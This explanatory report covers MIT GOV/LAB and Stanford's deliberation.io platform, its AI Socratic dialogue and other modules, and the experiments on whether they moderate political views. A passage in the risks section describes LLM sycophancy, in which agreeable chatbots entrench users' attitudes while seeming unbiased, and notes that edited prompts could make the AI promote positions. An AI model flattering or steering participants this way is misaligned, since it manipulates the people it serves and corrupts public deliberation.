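# MIT GOV/LAB's projects on AI-supported deliberation and civic engagement

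## The lab, its partners and how it works with practitioners

The MIT Governance Lab (MIT GOV/LAB) is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies how citizens hold governments to account and what makes people trust government. The political scientist Lily Tsai founded and directs the lab, which was new in May 2015. Since 2024 the lab has worked with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab on deliberation.io, an open-source online platform where AI tools help people reason about public questions. The two groups test those tools in randomized experiments and have begun trying the platform with governments, first in Washington, D.C.

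MIT GOV/LAB studied trust and accountability for years before it began working on AI. Its news archive from those years lists a study of the Ebola epidemic by Tsai, Benjamin Morse and Robert Blair, a World Bank study of tax morale (people's willingness to pay tax) with a survey experiment in 50 countries, and Tsai's book on how authoritarian regimes win support by punishing wrongdoers. The lab continues this work. In April 2026, it reported that improving services residents wanted in Malawi, such as waste management, led them to pay more tax and trust the government more.

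Governments often put services online with the help of a private company, which people may trust more than the state. *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya* (Chen, Kombo and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement in a randomized survey experiment. Participants learned about a new service portal from a firm, from the government or from both together. According to MIT GOV/LAB's page on co-author Salim Kombo, the team found no evidence that trust in the company passed to the government. This was one survey in one country, but it is a reason to doubt that a government can gain trust for a new online channel by working with a respected partner.

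### Deliberation, and why existing forums fall short

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people receive information and weigh reasons and other views before judging a public question. Some may change their minds in the process, whereas a poll records what people already think. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) argue in *DELIBERATION.IO*, the working paper that describes the platform, that ordinary surveys reduce complicated questions to yes-or-no choices or rating scales and lose the reasoning behind the answers.

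Town halls leave room for reasoning, but only for those who can attend at the scheduled time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that town halls and online comment threads both attract only some voices, which limits the solutions people think to propose and the preferences officials hear. Comment threads let people take part from anywhere, but they create other problems. According to MIT's *Bringing meaning into technology deployment* (2025), Tsai told an MIT symposium in May 2025 that technology now lets everyone have a say, but that the amount of information can overwhelm people and the incivility can make them feel unsafe. Pei and colleagues partly blame the design of the large social media platforms, which optimize for engagement rather than the quality of discussion.

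Governments have already used other tools, such as Pol.is and Remesh, to bring more people into policy-making. Pei and colleagues complain that developers released most such tools without thoroughly evaluating how they affect deliberation, and that many are closed to outside inspection. Tsai asked her audience to demand evidence of good outcomes from new technologies and to stop treating user numbers as a measure of success. That standard applies to her own project too. The experiments in the working paper compare one online design with another, so they cannot show that the platform does better than a town hall.

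### Who does what

The collaborators had worked together before the platform existed. In March 2024, Tsai, Pentland and colleagues published *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, which offered a framework for judging the opportunities and risks of using generative AI in online discussion. According to the Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), the partnership to build deliberation.io began in August 2024.

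At Stanford, Alex Pentland is the faculty lead (he also holds a chair at MIT), and the postdoctoral fellow José Ramón Enríquez leads the project. Jiaxin Pei, another postdoctoral fellow, integrates the AI and evaluates the platform, and Umar Patel is a research developer. At MIT, Tsai conducts the research with Pentland, and the lab's research director, Nuole (Lula) Chen, coordinates the work with the Washington government. Chen is also lead author of the experiment on the order in which participants see comments. Alia Braley, at the University of California, Berkeley, is lead author of the experiment on showing participants how everyone's answers are distributed.

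Each university tends to present the platform as its own. MIT GOV/LAB has called it "GOV/LAB's new AI tool", and the Stanford lab lists it as a flagship application. The working paper's author list better reflects the collaboration. Three of the seven authors are at Stanford, two at MIT and one at Berkeley, while Pentland belongs to both Stanford and MIT.

Pei and colleagues credit Project Liberty with funding the platform. The funder has its own interest in the subject. In November 2025, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Workshop on Deliberation, Governance and Decentralized Social Networks* (2025), the institute and Georgetown University held a workshop to assess what AI-assisted deliberation could do for online communities that want to govern themselves. MIT's program on the Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) added a seed grant for 2024–25, a round in which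 it received nearly 70 applications and gave the winners up to $100,000 each. The lab used the SERC project to pilot four modules, the building blocks of a deliberation on the platform.

The platform, the experiments on its modules and the Washington pilot are therefore joint work, while the guides on working with practitioners and the teaching on AI and democracy are the lab's alone. For that teaching, *Generative AI & Democracy Mini Syllabus* (Chen, 2025) pairs examples of AI opening up government, such as a chatbot that explained Kenya's 2024 Finance Bill, with examples of harm, such as fake audio of President Biden that discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting.

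### AI work outside deliberation.io

Students and affiliates carry out most of the lab's other AI work. Virgile Rennard, a postdoctoral associate since September 2025, leads a reading group on AI for democracy. MIT GOV/LAB's *AI for Democracy Reading Group presents posters* (2026) describes the four posters the group showed at MIT in April 2026. In the poster closest to the lab's main subject, Anji Zhang asked three large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can hold a written conversation, to vote on eight US bills. The LLMs received more information at each stage, from a summary through the full text and the parties' positions to transcripts of debate. On most bills, the congressional debate hardly changed the votes once the model had the party positions. An LLM instructed to act as a senator closely matched the Senate's actual votes, and the same model acting as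 a citizen came closer to public opinion. Zhang then had people argue about the Affordable Care Act with an LLM that took the other party's side. Their opinions changed more, and their feelings towards the other party grew warmer, when the LLM spoke as a fellow citizen.

Mohamed Abdelmeguid's poster showed that LLMs' predictions of a precinct's vote shifted substantially when he changed only the name of the state and kept the demographic data fixed, which is a reason not to replace real respondents with simulated ones. Woods Windham and Maria Santos proposed compulsory insurance for harm from AI, modeled on the US scheme for nuclear power. The last poster presented OpenAudit, which Jerik Cruz, a graduate fellow of the lab, runs with colleagues from outside it, so it is best regarded as a collaborators' project with ties to the lab. The team uses machine learning to extract data from the Philippine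 audit commission's reports, more than 30,000 since 1998, and scores towns by the share of auditors' recommendations they have carried out.

An earlier student group ran three studies, including one on deliberation.io. MIT GOV/LAB's *Generative AI and Democracy Reading Group presents their research* (2025) reports that, in another of the studies, neither human-written nor AI-written political news significantly changed readers' views, but readers' trust in a passage changed once they learned who or what had written it.

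Tsai also has a project with the MIT neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, "The Science of Respect", with funding from the MIT Human Insight Collaborative. MIT GOV/LAB did not mention AI when it announced the project in July 2025, and there is no documented reason to count it among the AI projects.

### Co-design, step by step

The lab calls its method engaged scholarship, which means rigorous research that academics and practitioners create together. Practitioners are the people who run programs in civic groups, charities or government offices. The working principle is co-design, so practitioners help choose the question and the method, and decide with the researchers how to use the results.

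The first step is finding a partner. *How to Have Difficult Conversations* (Lipovsek and Zomer, 2020), a guide to such collaborations, says that the lab tends to choose groups with a long presence in the communities it wants to study, and looks for people who want to learn from what fails as much as from what works. MIT GOV/LAB's *Practitioner in Residence Fellowship* describes an invitation-only program that brings some practitioners to MIT temporarily, giving them time to write up what they have learned and explore new research. Varja Lipovsek came through the fellowship after six years at the East African organization Twaweza. Luke Jordan, founder of the South African group Grassroot, used part of his fellowship to study how AI might advance democracy.

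In their guide, Lipovsek and Zomer advise each partner to be open about motives from the start, and suggest that both sides ask "why" five times to uncover them. The academic asks which decision the results will inform and how much certainty that decision requires. The practitioner asks whether the study has to produce a dissertation or journal article, and whether an experiment is essential. Lipovsek and Zomer also recommend a "phase zero", a few weeks of exploratory field research before anyone commits to a design. They suggest agreeing on exit points, for instance after the pilot, when either side may reopen the plan or stop.

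Chen, Tsai and Zomer, writing for the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics, describe the process as a loop borrowed from engineering. The practitioner directs the scoping and then leads the design of the program to be tested, because it has to fit the organization's mission and capacity. The academics lead the evaluation. Both then revise the program and, if the results justify it, repeat the process.

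The partners also settle early who owns the data, whether the practitioner may analyze it independently and what to black out before sharing. Practitioners get at least one round of questions and comments on a draft, but they do not approve the findings. The partners record all this in a work plan, usually a simple shared document, with a formal memorandum for large organizations. MIT GOV/LAB's *Engaged Scholarship Tools* (2020) includes a template for the plan and a matrix for listing the risks and benefits to everyone involved.

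Researchers have to make a deliberate effort to return results to their partners because the two work to different timelines. An academic article takes three to five years on average from data collection to publication, while a charity may have to report to its donors within the year. Lipovsek and Zomer therefore set a minimum package of a summary report, slides and descriptive statistics. The lab promises to report on a collaboration even when the results are unsuitable for a journal.

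### The mystery shoppers

Much of this advice draws on the lab's earlier work with Twaweza. In 2016 the two organizations began studying how local officials respond when citizens ask for public information. Tanzania was about to pass a freedom of information law, and Kenya passed one that year. The partners wanted to know whether national laws made any difference in local offices. MIT GOV/LAB (2018) published a frank account of the partnership, based on interviews with staff from both organizations.

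The method came from retail, where companies send "mystery shoppers" who pose as customers. In this study, local people requested information as ordinary citizens, without revealing that their requests were part of research. The lab randomly assigned each of them to justify the request with either a personal story about why they needed the information or their legal right to have it. The researchers expected the personal story to work better.

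Twaweza changed this research a good deal. The original agreement did not include mystery shoppers, an idea the two teams developed in conversation. Twaweza also supplied the shoppers from Uwezo, its network of citizens who campaign on education. Each shopper had to live in or near the district because officials might have recognized an outsider, and the lab judged that the studies would probably not have happened without the network. MIT GOV/LAB's *Testing Access to Information in Tanzania with Mystery Shoppers* (2019) reports that, in a random sample of 26 districts, public works departments fulfilled 10 of 21 requests and the offices of the district executive directors fulfilled 2 of 25. MIT GOV/LAB's *Testing Access to Information in Kenya with Mystery Shoppers* reports that 84% of the answers there were in English only.

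The project fell far behind schedule. The shoppers in Tanzania finished in early 2016, but Twaweza didn't receive the final draft until October 2017. An early analysis had suggested that the choice of justification mattered. Later adjustments removed the effect, but by then incorrect results had gone out and the Kenya study had begun with the same question. If Twaweza had known, it might have preferred to study gender or officials' discretion in Kenya. It also lost credibility with funders because it had nothing to show them when the fiscal year ended. Twaweza's Kenya office never really treated the project as its own. The lab has since set up a process for checking its analyses and begun writing work plans with its partners.

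### When the partner has a stake in the answer

Practitioners know things that researchers do not, and they often have a reason to want a particular result. One partner in Nigeria hoped a study of public opinion would confirm what it had concluded from its work with communities, so that it could use the results in its political advocacy. Before they settled on the research question, the MIT researcher on the project, whom Lipovsek and Zomer quote, discussed the possible outcomes with the partner, including the possibility that the study would find no effect. The partner could then decide how far to support a study that might not help its case.

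Along with that conversation, the lab relies on a division of authority. Practitioners have a large say in choosing the research questions, academics lead the evaluation, and nobody outside the research team can veto a finding. This protects the findings better than the choice of questions, since a partner can still steer a study away from a subject that might embarrass it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that following a partner's changing priorities can make a rigorous design harder to carry out.

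The lab's work with Grassroot shows how hard the rules are to apply. The lab agreed to evaluate Grassroot's pilot WhatsApp course for community organizers, expecting the course to grow. It later learned that Grassroot's leaders were leaving, and that they wanted the pilot to help answer whether civic technology can build lasting social movements, a much larger question that the study could only begin to answer. Alisa Zomer, who wrote the case study, admits that the lab continued partly because it had already spent weeks in the country, and thinks that decision points during the project could have helped. She also notes that the lab paid all the research costs and never really told Grassroot what they were. The partner with the money often has more power, and she and Lipovsek concede that their guide cannot correct a major imbalance of power.

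The lab wrote these rules with a partner's hopes for the results in mind. On deliberation.io, the researchers also have such hopes, because they build the modules they evaluate. Their main safeguard is openness. The code is public, and Pei and colleagues have committed to sharing anonymized data from the deliberations with other researchers.

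## Designing an online deliberation with deliberation.io

In their March 2024 framework, *Generative AI for Pro-Democracy Platforms*, Tsai and colleagues asked designers, at a minimum, to preserve people's agency and autonomy, encourage mutual respect, promote fairness, equality and inclusion, and strengthen the capacity for active citizenship. In a talk the following month, printed in Pentland and Tsai's *Creating New Models for a Better World with AI* (2024), Tsai said an online forum should let people observe a discussion before they join it, just as someone on a balcony can watch the street before deciding whether to go down. She calls this "reserved sociability".

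Two years later, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, used the same four principles to persuade machine learning researchers that AI should facilitate democratic deliberation at scale. They define agency as people's ability to reflect and choose without manipulation, so AI may inform a choice but must not make it. Mutual respect includes flagging offensive language and suggesting other wording, as long as the disagreement remains. Equality and inclusion mean that people can take part whatever their language or literacy, and that no person, bot or elite group dominates. To augment active citizenship, AI should help people find information and understand one another but stay out of formal decisions, and citizens have to deliberate themselves because the benefits come from taking part.

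Enríquez and colleagues argue for using AI mainly on grounds of cost. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and such forums need trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants. An LLM can question each new participant, sort thousands of comments and check them for abuse, and each extra person adds only a little computing. Enríquez and colleagues do not want AI to speed up the weighing of reasons, which they regard as inherently slow. They also concede that the evidence shows parts of the approach working in carefully designed settings, but not reliably in every deployment.

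Tsai is more guarded. At a May 2026 forum, reported in MIT SHASS's *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* (June 2026), she said that in many ways AI runs against the norms and commitments a healthy democracy needs, so designers must know democratic values and evaluate their work rigorously. She offered the team's Socratic chatbot as an example of AI doing some good. Bailey Flanigan, a political scientist on the same panel, was skeptical of using AI to bring people to consensus faster, because a more efficient democracy can lose the rituals through which people come together and decide.

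The platform's principles are open science, transparency, flexibility, human agency and accessibility. Agency is also one of Enríquez and colleagues' four principles, and accessibility is part of another, inclusion. Their principle of mutual respect has no counterpart on the platform's list, so it depends heavily on the modules an organizer picks. They deliberately left out transparency, reasoning that a manipulative system could be entirely open about how it works.

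### An organizer's choices, in order

The organizer starts with the question, then enters a title, a description and an overall structure. A scale from opposition to support works well for a specific proposal, but a broad question ("What should the city do about traffic?") needs to allow answers the organizer has not thought of.

Next come the modules, which the organizer drags into place. Pei and colleagues list seven.

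| Module | What it does | Reason to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Shows background information or instructions | Gives everyone the same starting facts |
| Likert | Asks for a position on a scale | Records strength of opinion and supplies data for Face of the Crowd |
| Select | Offers fixed options | Suits a choice between defined proposals |
| Text | Collects an answer in the participant's own words | Keeps the reasons that a scale loses |
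| AI Socratic dialogue | Has an LLM ask about the participant's own view | Prompts reflection without a human facilitator |
| Face of the Crowd | Shows how everyone answered a scale question | Can correct false beliefs about what others think |
| Comment voting | Lets participants submit comments and vote on other people's | Shows which ideas win support from others |

They also mention a tool for dividing points among options, which would help when participants have to trade one priority against another.

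The Socratic dialogue asks people to spell out the arguments for their position and adds no outside information. In the experiments in *Beyond argumentation*, people who used it felt as much in control as those given other writing tasks. But the module's neutrality depends on the organizer, who can edit the prompts that steer the AI. Changing a few words could make the AI promote a position instead of asking people about their own.

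Designers who use comment voting must decide the order in which participants see other people's comments. The team has tried a random order, an order that starts with comments close to the participant's own view and moves away, and the reverse. Results from a pilot favored starting with comments close to the participant's view. One plausible explanation is that people listen more readily to opponents once they have seen their own side represented.

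The organizer then arranges the modules on pages. Pei and colleagues describe a sequence in which participants receive information, reflect individually, see other people's views, and then make a final judgment. The order matters because if participants see a chart before they answer, the organizer can't learn what they would have said without it.

Some modules also link to others. Face of the Crowd must be linked to a particular scale, and comment voting can be linked to a text box so that people vote on what others typed there. The platform stores the modules, links and page order as one configuration in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Researchers can share this configuration with colleagues who want to repeat the study.

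Before launch, the organizer previews the whole deliberation as a participant would see it, and the software checks for missing fields and faulty links. Changing the status from "draft" to "active" opens the deliberation to people with the public link. The other settings are "paused" and "completed". A live dashboard shows the response rate, how many people complete each module and how they answer. If many people give up at the same module, it may be confusing or too long. The organizer can pause the deliberation to fix the module, but early and late participants will then have answered slightly different questions.

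Finally, the organizer exports the data as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open. A unique token, rather than a name, links each participant's answers. The platform also stores conversations with the AI, in which people may mention an employer or a street. Anyone planning to publish the data should therefore read the free text first.

### A two-page example

Pei and colleagues give the configuration for a short deliberation on an unnamed policy. The first page has a single five-point scale from "Strongly Oppose" to "Strongly Support". The second page shows Face of the Crowd, which draws on that scale, and a text box where participants explain their position.

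Suppose 100 people have answered as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Step on the scale | Participants (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 (strongly oppose) | 12 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 (strongly support) | 15 |

One participant chose step 1. On the second page, she sees a chart showing that 11 others agree with her, 24 people are in the middle and 46 lean towards the policy. Only 15 of those 46 chose the top step, so most of her opponents are less extreme than she may have imagined. She could have learned almost none of this from the average, 3.2. She then types her reasons.

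The chart updates as answers arrive, so people who come early see different results from those who come later. When only five people have answered, each answer makes up a fifth of the chart. The chart also includes only people who followed the link, who may be quite unlike the population the policy affects.

An organizer would probably want to move the text box to the first page, because participants write their reasons with the chart in front of them and may already be responding to it. The example also has only one rating, so the organizer can't tell whether anyone's view changed without adding a second scale, probably on a third page. Asking participants to revise their original rating instead would be riskier, because the organizer might lose the answer they gave before seeing the chart.

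### How Dynamic Deliberation works

Unlike the two-page example, which each person goes through once, Dynamic Deliberation brings the group back for another round. Alia Braley and colleagues developed it in *Beyond Moderation* (2025) because people in online political discussions often get stuck repeating familiar arguments.

In the team's test, participants rated an issue from 0 to 100, wrote a comment of up to 280 characters and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's comments. They could not reply to one another directly. An LLM then drafted a statement of the group's main area of agreement for participants to vote on. It also proposed a narrower question for the next round, where more detailed discussion might extend the agreement. Participants rated the issue again at the end. The organizer decides how much support a statement needs to count as consensus, and how diverse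 its supporters must be.

Suppose a group is discussing whether to ban cars from a shopping street, and people on both sides say that shops must still receive deliveries. The AI could draft a statement to that effect and then ask at what hours vans should be allowed in. Without the format, participants would simply go on discussing the ban. (Pei and colleagues also use the phrase "dynamic deliberations" for a separate feature in beta testing, which changes the sequence of modules according to a person's answers.)

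The closest comparison is the Habermas Machine, a system of LLMs that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a procedure in which participants write their opinions, the system drafts several group statements, and participants vote for the one they prefer. They then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions for another vote. Dynamic Deliberation differs in that it also changes what people talk about.

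Dynamic Deliberation is hard to reconcile with one argument in the 2026 position paper, whose three authors all worked on the format. Enríquez and colleagues approve of AI that finds consensus among positions people have written, but warn that AI that generates consensus statements, as Dynamic Deliberation does, risks replacing human deliberation. Participants can vote to reject a statement they dislike, but the vote is a weaker check on the agenda. An AI that looks for questions likely to produce agreement may lead a group away from the disagreement that matters most, so participants should also be able to reject its question.

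### How Pol.is differs

Pol.is centers on one activity, in which participants submit short comments and vote on each other's. An algorithm then groups people who vote alike, draws a map of the groups and highlights comments popular across them. The organizer mostly adjusts this activity, using settings that The Computational Democracy Project lists. These include whether participants can see the map, whether they can add comments and whether a moderator must approve comments first. On deliberation.io, the organizer chooses the activities themselves, and voting on comments is only one of them.

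The two platforms also show people different things about the group. In the invented example, two people at step 4 look identical on Face of the Crowd. Pol.is might put them in different groups, because one supports the policy to save money and the other to help poorer residents, and they vote differently on statements about each reason. The Pol.is map would not show how strongly either of them supports the policy.

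Like Pol.is, deliberation.io disables direct replies, according to Enríquez and colleagues. In Noema's *Participation At Scale Can Repair The Public Square*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, credits the Pol.is map with showing people "the face of the crowd" and says that people stop wasting time on divisive statements if the reply button is also removed.

A policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute found Pol.is most useful for "broad listening", or learning the range of opinion in a group, although participants had trouble understanding the final Pol.is report. Pol.is therefore seems the better choice when an organizer does not yet know the main positions. Deliberation.io is more useful when the organizer has a definite question and wants people to think about it before they answer.

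### Risks and safeguards

LLMs tend to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Users also thought these chatbots were unbiased, so an organizer cannot rely on participants to notice the problem or treat their satisfaction as proof of quality. The platform guards against sycophancy mainly by having the Socratic dialogue ask questions without supplying arguments. A chatbot that asks only for arguments in favor of a person's view could still entrench it, but the team's experiments suggest that the dialogue moderates people's views. Enríquez and colleagues also want benchmarks that score AI systems on the quality of deliberation, which do not yet exist.

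Training bias is a greater danger when the AI writes a statement for a group than in a Socratic dialogue, where the participant supplies the content. Model outputs reflect values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and model summaries underrepresent minority views and vary with the order of the comments. In Dynamic Deliberation, if the AI leaves a minority's concerns out of its statement, the next question may omit them too. Enríquez and colleagues propose testing models on diverse benchmarks, making the people who help train them more representative and letting participants flag misrepresentation. Pei and colleagues describe none of these measures as part of the platform, and in 2025 they still listed support for multiple languages as a future priority.

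People who hand their thinking to an AI may also become worse at reasoning for themselves. The platform has a solid safeguard against this because an organizer can build a deliberation without any AI. Participants also write their own answers and can change them. Enríquez and colleagues also propose making AI help optional for each participant, offering several suggestions instead of one, and requiring human approval of anything the AI writes. The vote in Dynamic Deliberation provides some of that approval, but the working paper on the platform does not describe the other two protections.

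Face of the Crowd creates pressure to conform. If the participant at step 1 moves to step 2 after seeing the chart, she may have learned something about her opponents, or she may dislike being in a small minority. The rating alone doesn't show which. Pei and colleagues say they designed the display to inform people without pressuring them, but that intent doesn't show that the display avoids pressure. Anonymity protects her better, and so does a page order that records her view before she sees anyone else's. An organizer has to choose that order, and could also ask her why she moved.

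Published accounts of the platform differ on how it checks who is taking part. Tsai argued in her 2024 talk that a platform should confirm that participants are real people who are entitled to take part, while keeping them anonymous. Enríquez and colleagues write that deliberation.io requires identity verification and permits pseudonyms. Pei and colleagues describe only a public link, a token for each participant and a limit on the rate of requests. A token cannot prove that two sets of answers came from two people. This hardly matters in a classroom, but a government that wants to report its residents' views should find out whether the platform verifies identity before it sends out the link.

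## Testing whether the tools change what people think and say

The team has run randomized experiments on four of its tools: the AI Socratic dialogue, Face of the Crowd, comment ordering and Dynamic Deliberation. It has published the most about the Socratic dialogue. For all four, the public summaries give the direction of the results but hardly any numbers.

### Guns and mental illness

In the first experiment on the Socratic dialogue, Americans were asked whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy firearms. Braley (2025) registered the design with the American Economic Association in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*. Under the plan, the platform would randomly assign each of 1,500 participants to one of five tasks.

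| Task | What participants did | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an LLM's open questions about their argument | (the tool under test) |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Writing down one's reasons is enough |
| Emotion regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with an LLM | People simply calmed down |
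| Grammar correction | Had an LLM fix their spelling and phrasing | Any contact with an LLM has the effect |
| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load | Time passed |

If the team had compared the dialogue only with waiting, any of the other explanations could have accounted for a difference.

The platform also divided participants at random into three payment groups. Participants in the first group could earn $1 on top of base pay of about $2.50 if their argument ranked in the top quarter for thoughtfulness. Those in the second group got a one-in-ten chance of $10 for the same ranking. The third group received only the base pay.

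Braley registered two main outcomes. Human coders and an LLM would score the thoughtfulness of each participant's main comment from 0 to 6, and participants would mark their position on a slider from −5 to +5. The team also planned to record participants' votes on comments the researchers had planted and their willingness to donate to a nonprofit.

The dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction did, according to the abstract of *Beyond argumentation*. Enríquez, the sole author, released the paper in October 2025. The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not mention the payments or the waiting group.

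Pei and colleagues chart what appears to be the same experiment, also without printing the estimates. The chart's position scale extends 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) in each direction, so the shift was presumably smaller than that. The scale runs from majority views to minority views, not from extreme to moderate. If most participants started on one side, a shift towards the minority view would moderate most of them but make those already in the minority more extreme. The published summaries do not show whether both sides moved towards the middle.

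### How small a difference could the experiment find?

In an unregistered pilot in September 2024, thoughtfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 6 had a standard deviation of about 2.28. The standard deviation would have been 2.0 if each whole-number score had been equally common, so many comments probably scored near one end or the other.

With 300 people in each group, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect between two tasks is:

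(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.28 × √(2/300) ≈ 0.52 points

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The square root reflects the sampling error in the two groups' averages, which shrinks as the groups grow.

Braley registered a range of 0.3 to 0.55 points, and the calculated figure is close to the top of it. The bottom of the range looks optimistic, because even two groups of 750 could not detect an effect smaller than 0.33 points unless the analysis adjusted for something like participants' earlier answers. For the share of people who moved towards the middle, the same formula gives about 10 percentage points, also the top of the range registered for that measure.

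The experiment could easily miss a modest improvement, because the smallest difference it could reliably detect was half a point on a six-point scale, which is already noticeable. It had much less chance of showing whether a bonus made the dialogue work better, because that comparison had only about 100 people on each side, which raised the smallest detectable difference to 0.9 points.

### Abortion, handguns and voter ID

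The second experiment was larger and simpler. The registered plan was for 4,000 people, half doing the Socratic dialogue and half the grammar correction. If scores varied as much as in the pilot, groups of 2,000 could reveal a difference of 0.2 points. *Beyond argumentation* reports 5,000 participants across both experiments, below the 5,500 planned.

Participants with extreme views on abortion, handgun regulation or voter ID requirements moderated their positions after the dialogue. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and made more cross-partisan donations. These donations may be stated intentions rather than money, because the registration describes willingness to donate as a yes-or-no measure. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even without a dialogue, but this cannot explain the difference between the two groups because it would affect both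 equally.

The effect was largest on abortion, where Democrats and Republicans already agreed most. It was concentrated among people who had little confidence in their initial view, readily took cues from political leaders and had little contact with the other party. These are probably the people whose opinions are easiest to change. The dialogue may have much less effect on confident partisans discussing an issue that sharply divides the parties, which is where a government would most want help.

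A follow-up one month later found "mixed persistence", in the abstract's words, with little effect on issues the participants had not discussed. These results are weak evidence that a single dialogue teaches people a lasting habit of reflection.

The second experiment's result is also harder to explain than the first's. It compared Socratic questioning with grammar correction, which involves no conversation about the issue, so any other discussion with an LLM might have had the same effect. Some participants may have guessed that they were expected to soften their view when the chatbot questioned it.

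### The registration

Enríquez describes both experiments as preregistered, which normally means the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before they knew the results. The registry received the entry on February 26, 2025, and published it two days later. The entry lists the intervention as running from February 6 to February 28. If those dates are correct, the team registered the experiment 20 days after it began, and the public entry includes no explanation.

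Late registration weakens the protection against choosing a measure after seeing which one shows an effect, particularly on a platform with a live dashboard of participants' answers. The assignment was still random, though, and the team may not have looked at any outcomes before registering.

The public entry also leaves some of those choices open. It defines the change in position as an absolute change on the slider, which, taken literally, would also count a move to a more extreme view. The power calculation treats the same outcome as a yes-or-no measure. The entry does not list the second experiment's three topics, although the team updated it in August 2025. The full analysis plan might resolve these questions, but readers must request access.

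### Did people argue better?

Pei and colleagues report that the dialogue led people to write more thoughtful arguments. *Beyond argumentation* attributes the moderation in people's positions to greater consideration of other perspectives, not to better arguments. Both findings can be true, since a tool could improve people's arguments and moderate their positions without the first causing the second.

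A change in the measure may also be part of the answer. The registered thoughtfulness score combined clarity, coherence and depth, while the score in Pei and colleagues' chart also includes diversity. If the dialogue mainly led people to mention more points of view, the charted score would rise even if their arguments were no clearer or deeper. The team should publish separate results for the four components to show whether this happened.

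The evidence about perspectives comes from text analysis of the conversations, which is a weakness because someone answering questions about gun policy has more opportunity to mention an opposing view than someone whose punctuation an LLM is correcting. Comments written after the task would be a fairer test because everyone writes them under the same instructions.

### Charts, comment order and AI facilitation

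The team tested Face of the Crowd, the chart of everyone's answers, on the question of whether the government should use the military against peaceful protest. Pei and colleagues report that seeing the chart increased agreement across party lines that peaceful protest deserves protection. They also report that it made people more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives, but they do not state the sample size or the estimates.

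Partisans tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and Enríquez and colleagues attribute the result to correcting this false belief. This is plausible, and they cite a large study by Voelkel and colleagues in which correcting such beliefs was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. If they are right, the chart should help most when people agree more than they realize. On a question that divides a group, an accurate chart would show the division, and the military experiment cannot show how people would respond to that.

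The comment ordering study was a pilot in which participants stated their preferences and then saw other people's comments in one of the three orders. Starting with similar comments gave people a stronger sense of respect, and a stronger sense that the process was legitimate and represented them, than random order did. Participants also said whether they would support a decision reached this way, but Pei and colleagues do not report in words either that result or the results for the opposite order. Enríquez and colleagues discuss the study under field experiments and write that it "demonstrate[s]" the effect, which is too strong a claim for a pilot with no published sample size.

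The pilot's outcomes are also all perceptions. An organizer could make a consultation feel fairer by reordering the comments without changing how officials use them.

*Beyond Moderation* reports that Dynamic Deliberation, in which AI drafts a consensus statement and proposes the next question, led to more nuanced conversations and to outcomes that participants preferred. The effects were strongest among people with the most extreme initial views. The abstract gives no sample size or estimates of the effects. The comparison group continued with the original question, and the team judged nuance partly by the range of topics and words in the comments. A new question would broaden the range of topics almost automatically, whoever wrote it. Giving another group a follow-up question from a human facilitator would show how much the AI contributes.

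### Arguing one's own side with a chatbot

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment that is useful for comparison. Of the 527 American Democrats and Republicans recruited, 469 argued with a chatbot about an issue such as voting by mail, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to defend their own view and others the opposite view. The chatbot always took the other side, either as an opponent in a debate or as a partner in a discussion.

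People who defended their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side on the issue than people who argued against their own view. The gap between how they rated their own side and their opponents also shrank more, by 0.21. Zhu and colleagues had expected people to soften more when they argued against their own view, as students do in classroom debates. People who defended their own view with a chatbot shifted their position 0.43 standard deviations more than those who defended it in an essay.

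This fits the finding that people can moderate their views while defending what they already believe. The mechanism is probably different, though, because Zhu and colleagues' chatbot supplied counterarguments that could persuade people directly, whereas the Socratic dialogue adds no outside information. Zhu and colleagues also disguised their study as data collection for AI training, so participants were less likely to soften their views to please the researchers.

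The gains faded here too. When participants returned two weeks later for a session on a new topic, the gap between their ratings of the two sides had widened again. Their positions on issues they had not discussed never changed. Offering £1 for a good performance did not reduce hostility either, so the unreported payment results in the gun experiment might be similar.

The comparison with essays is the weakest part of the study because so few participants wrote one. Zhu and colleagues found that the chatbot conditions, taken together, did not reduce hostility significantly more than writing an essay did. About a third of participants did not return for the second session, and 17% of those told to argue against their own view failed to do so.

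### Is a private exchange with a machine deliberation?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that using a machine to find consensus without human interaction is not deliberation. He is criticizing the Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Sætra considers agreement on a text a poor measure of success, because people learn what others value through disagreement and emotional reactions. The study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

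His objection applies even more strongly to the Socratic dialogue, in which the participant never responds to anyone else's opinion. Enríquez and colleagues have a reasonable reply, since they treat reflection as one stage of a longer process in which people also exchange arguments and combine the results. They add that online discussion can reduce the influence of a speaker's status.

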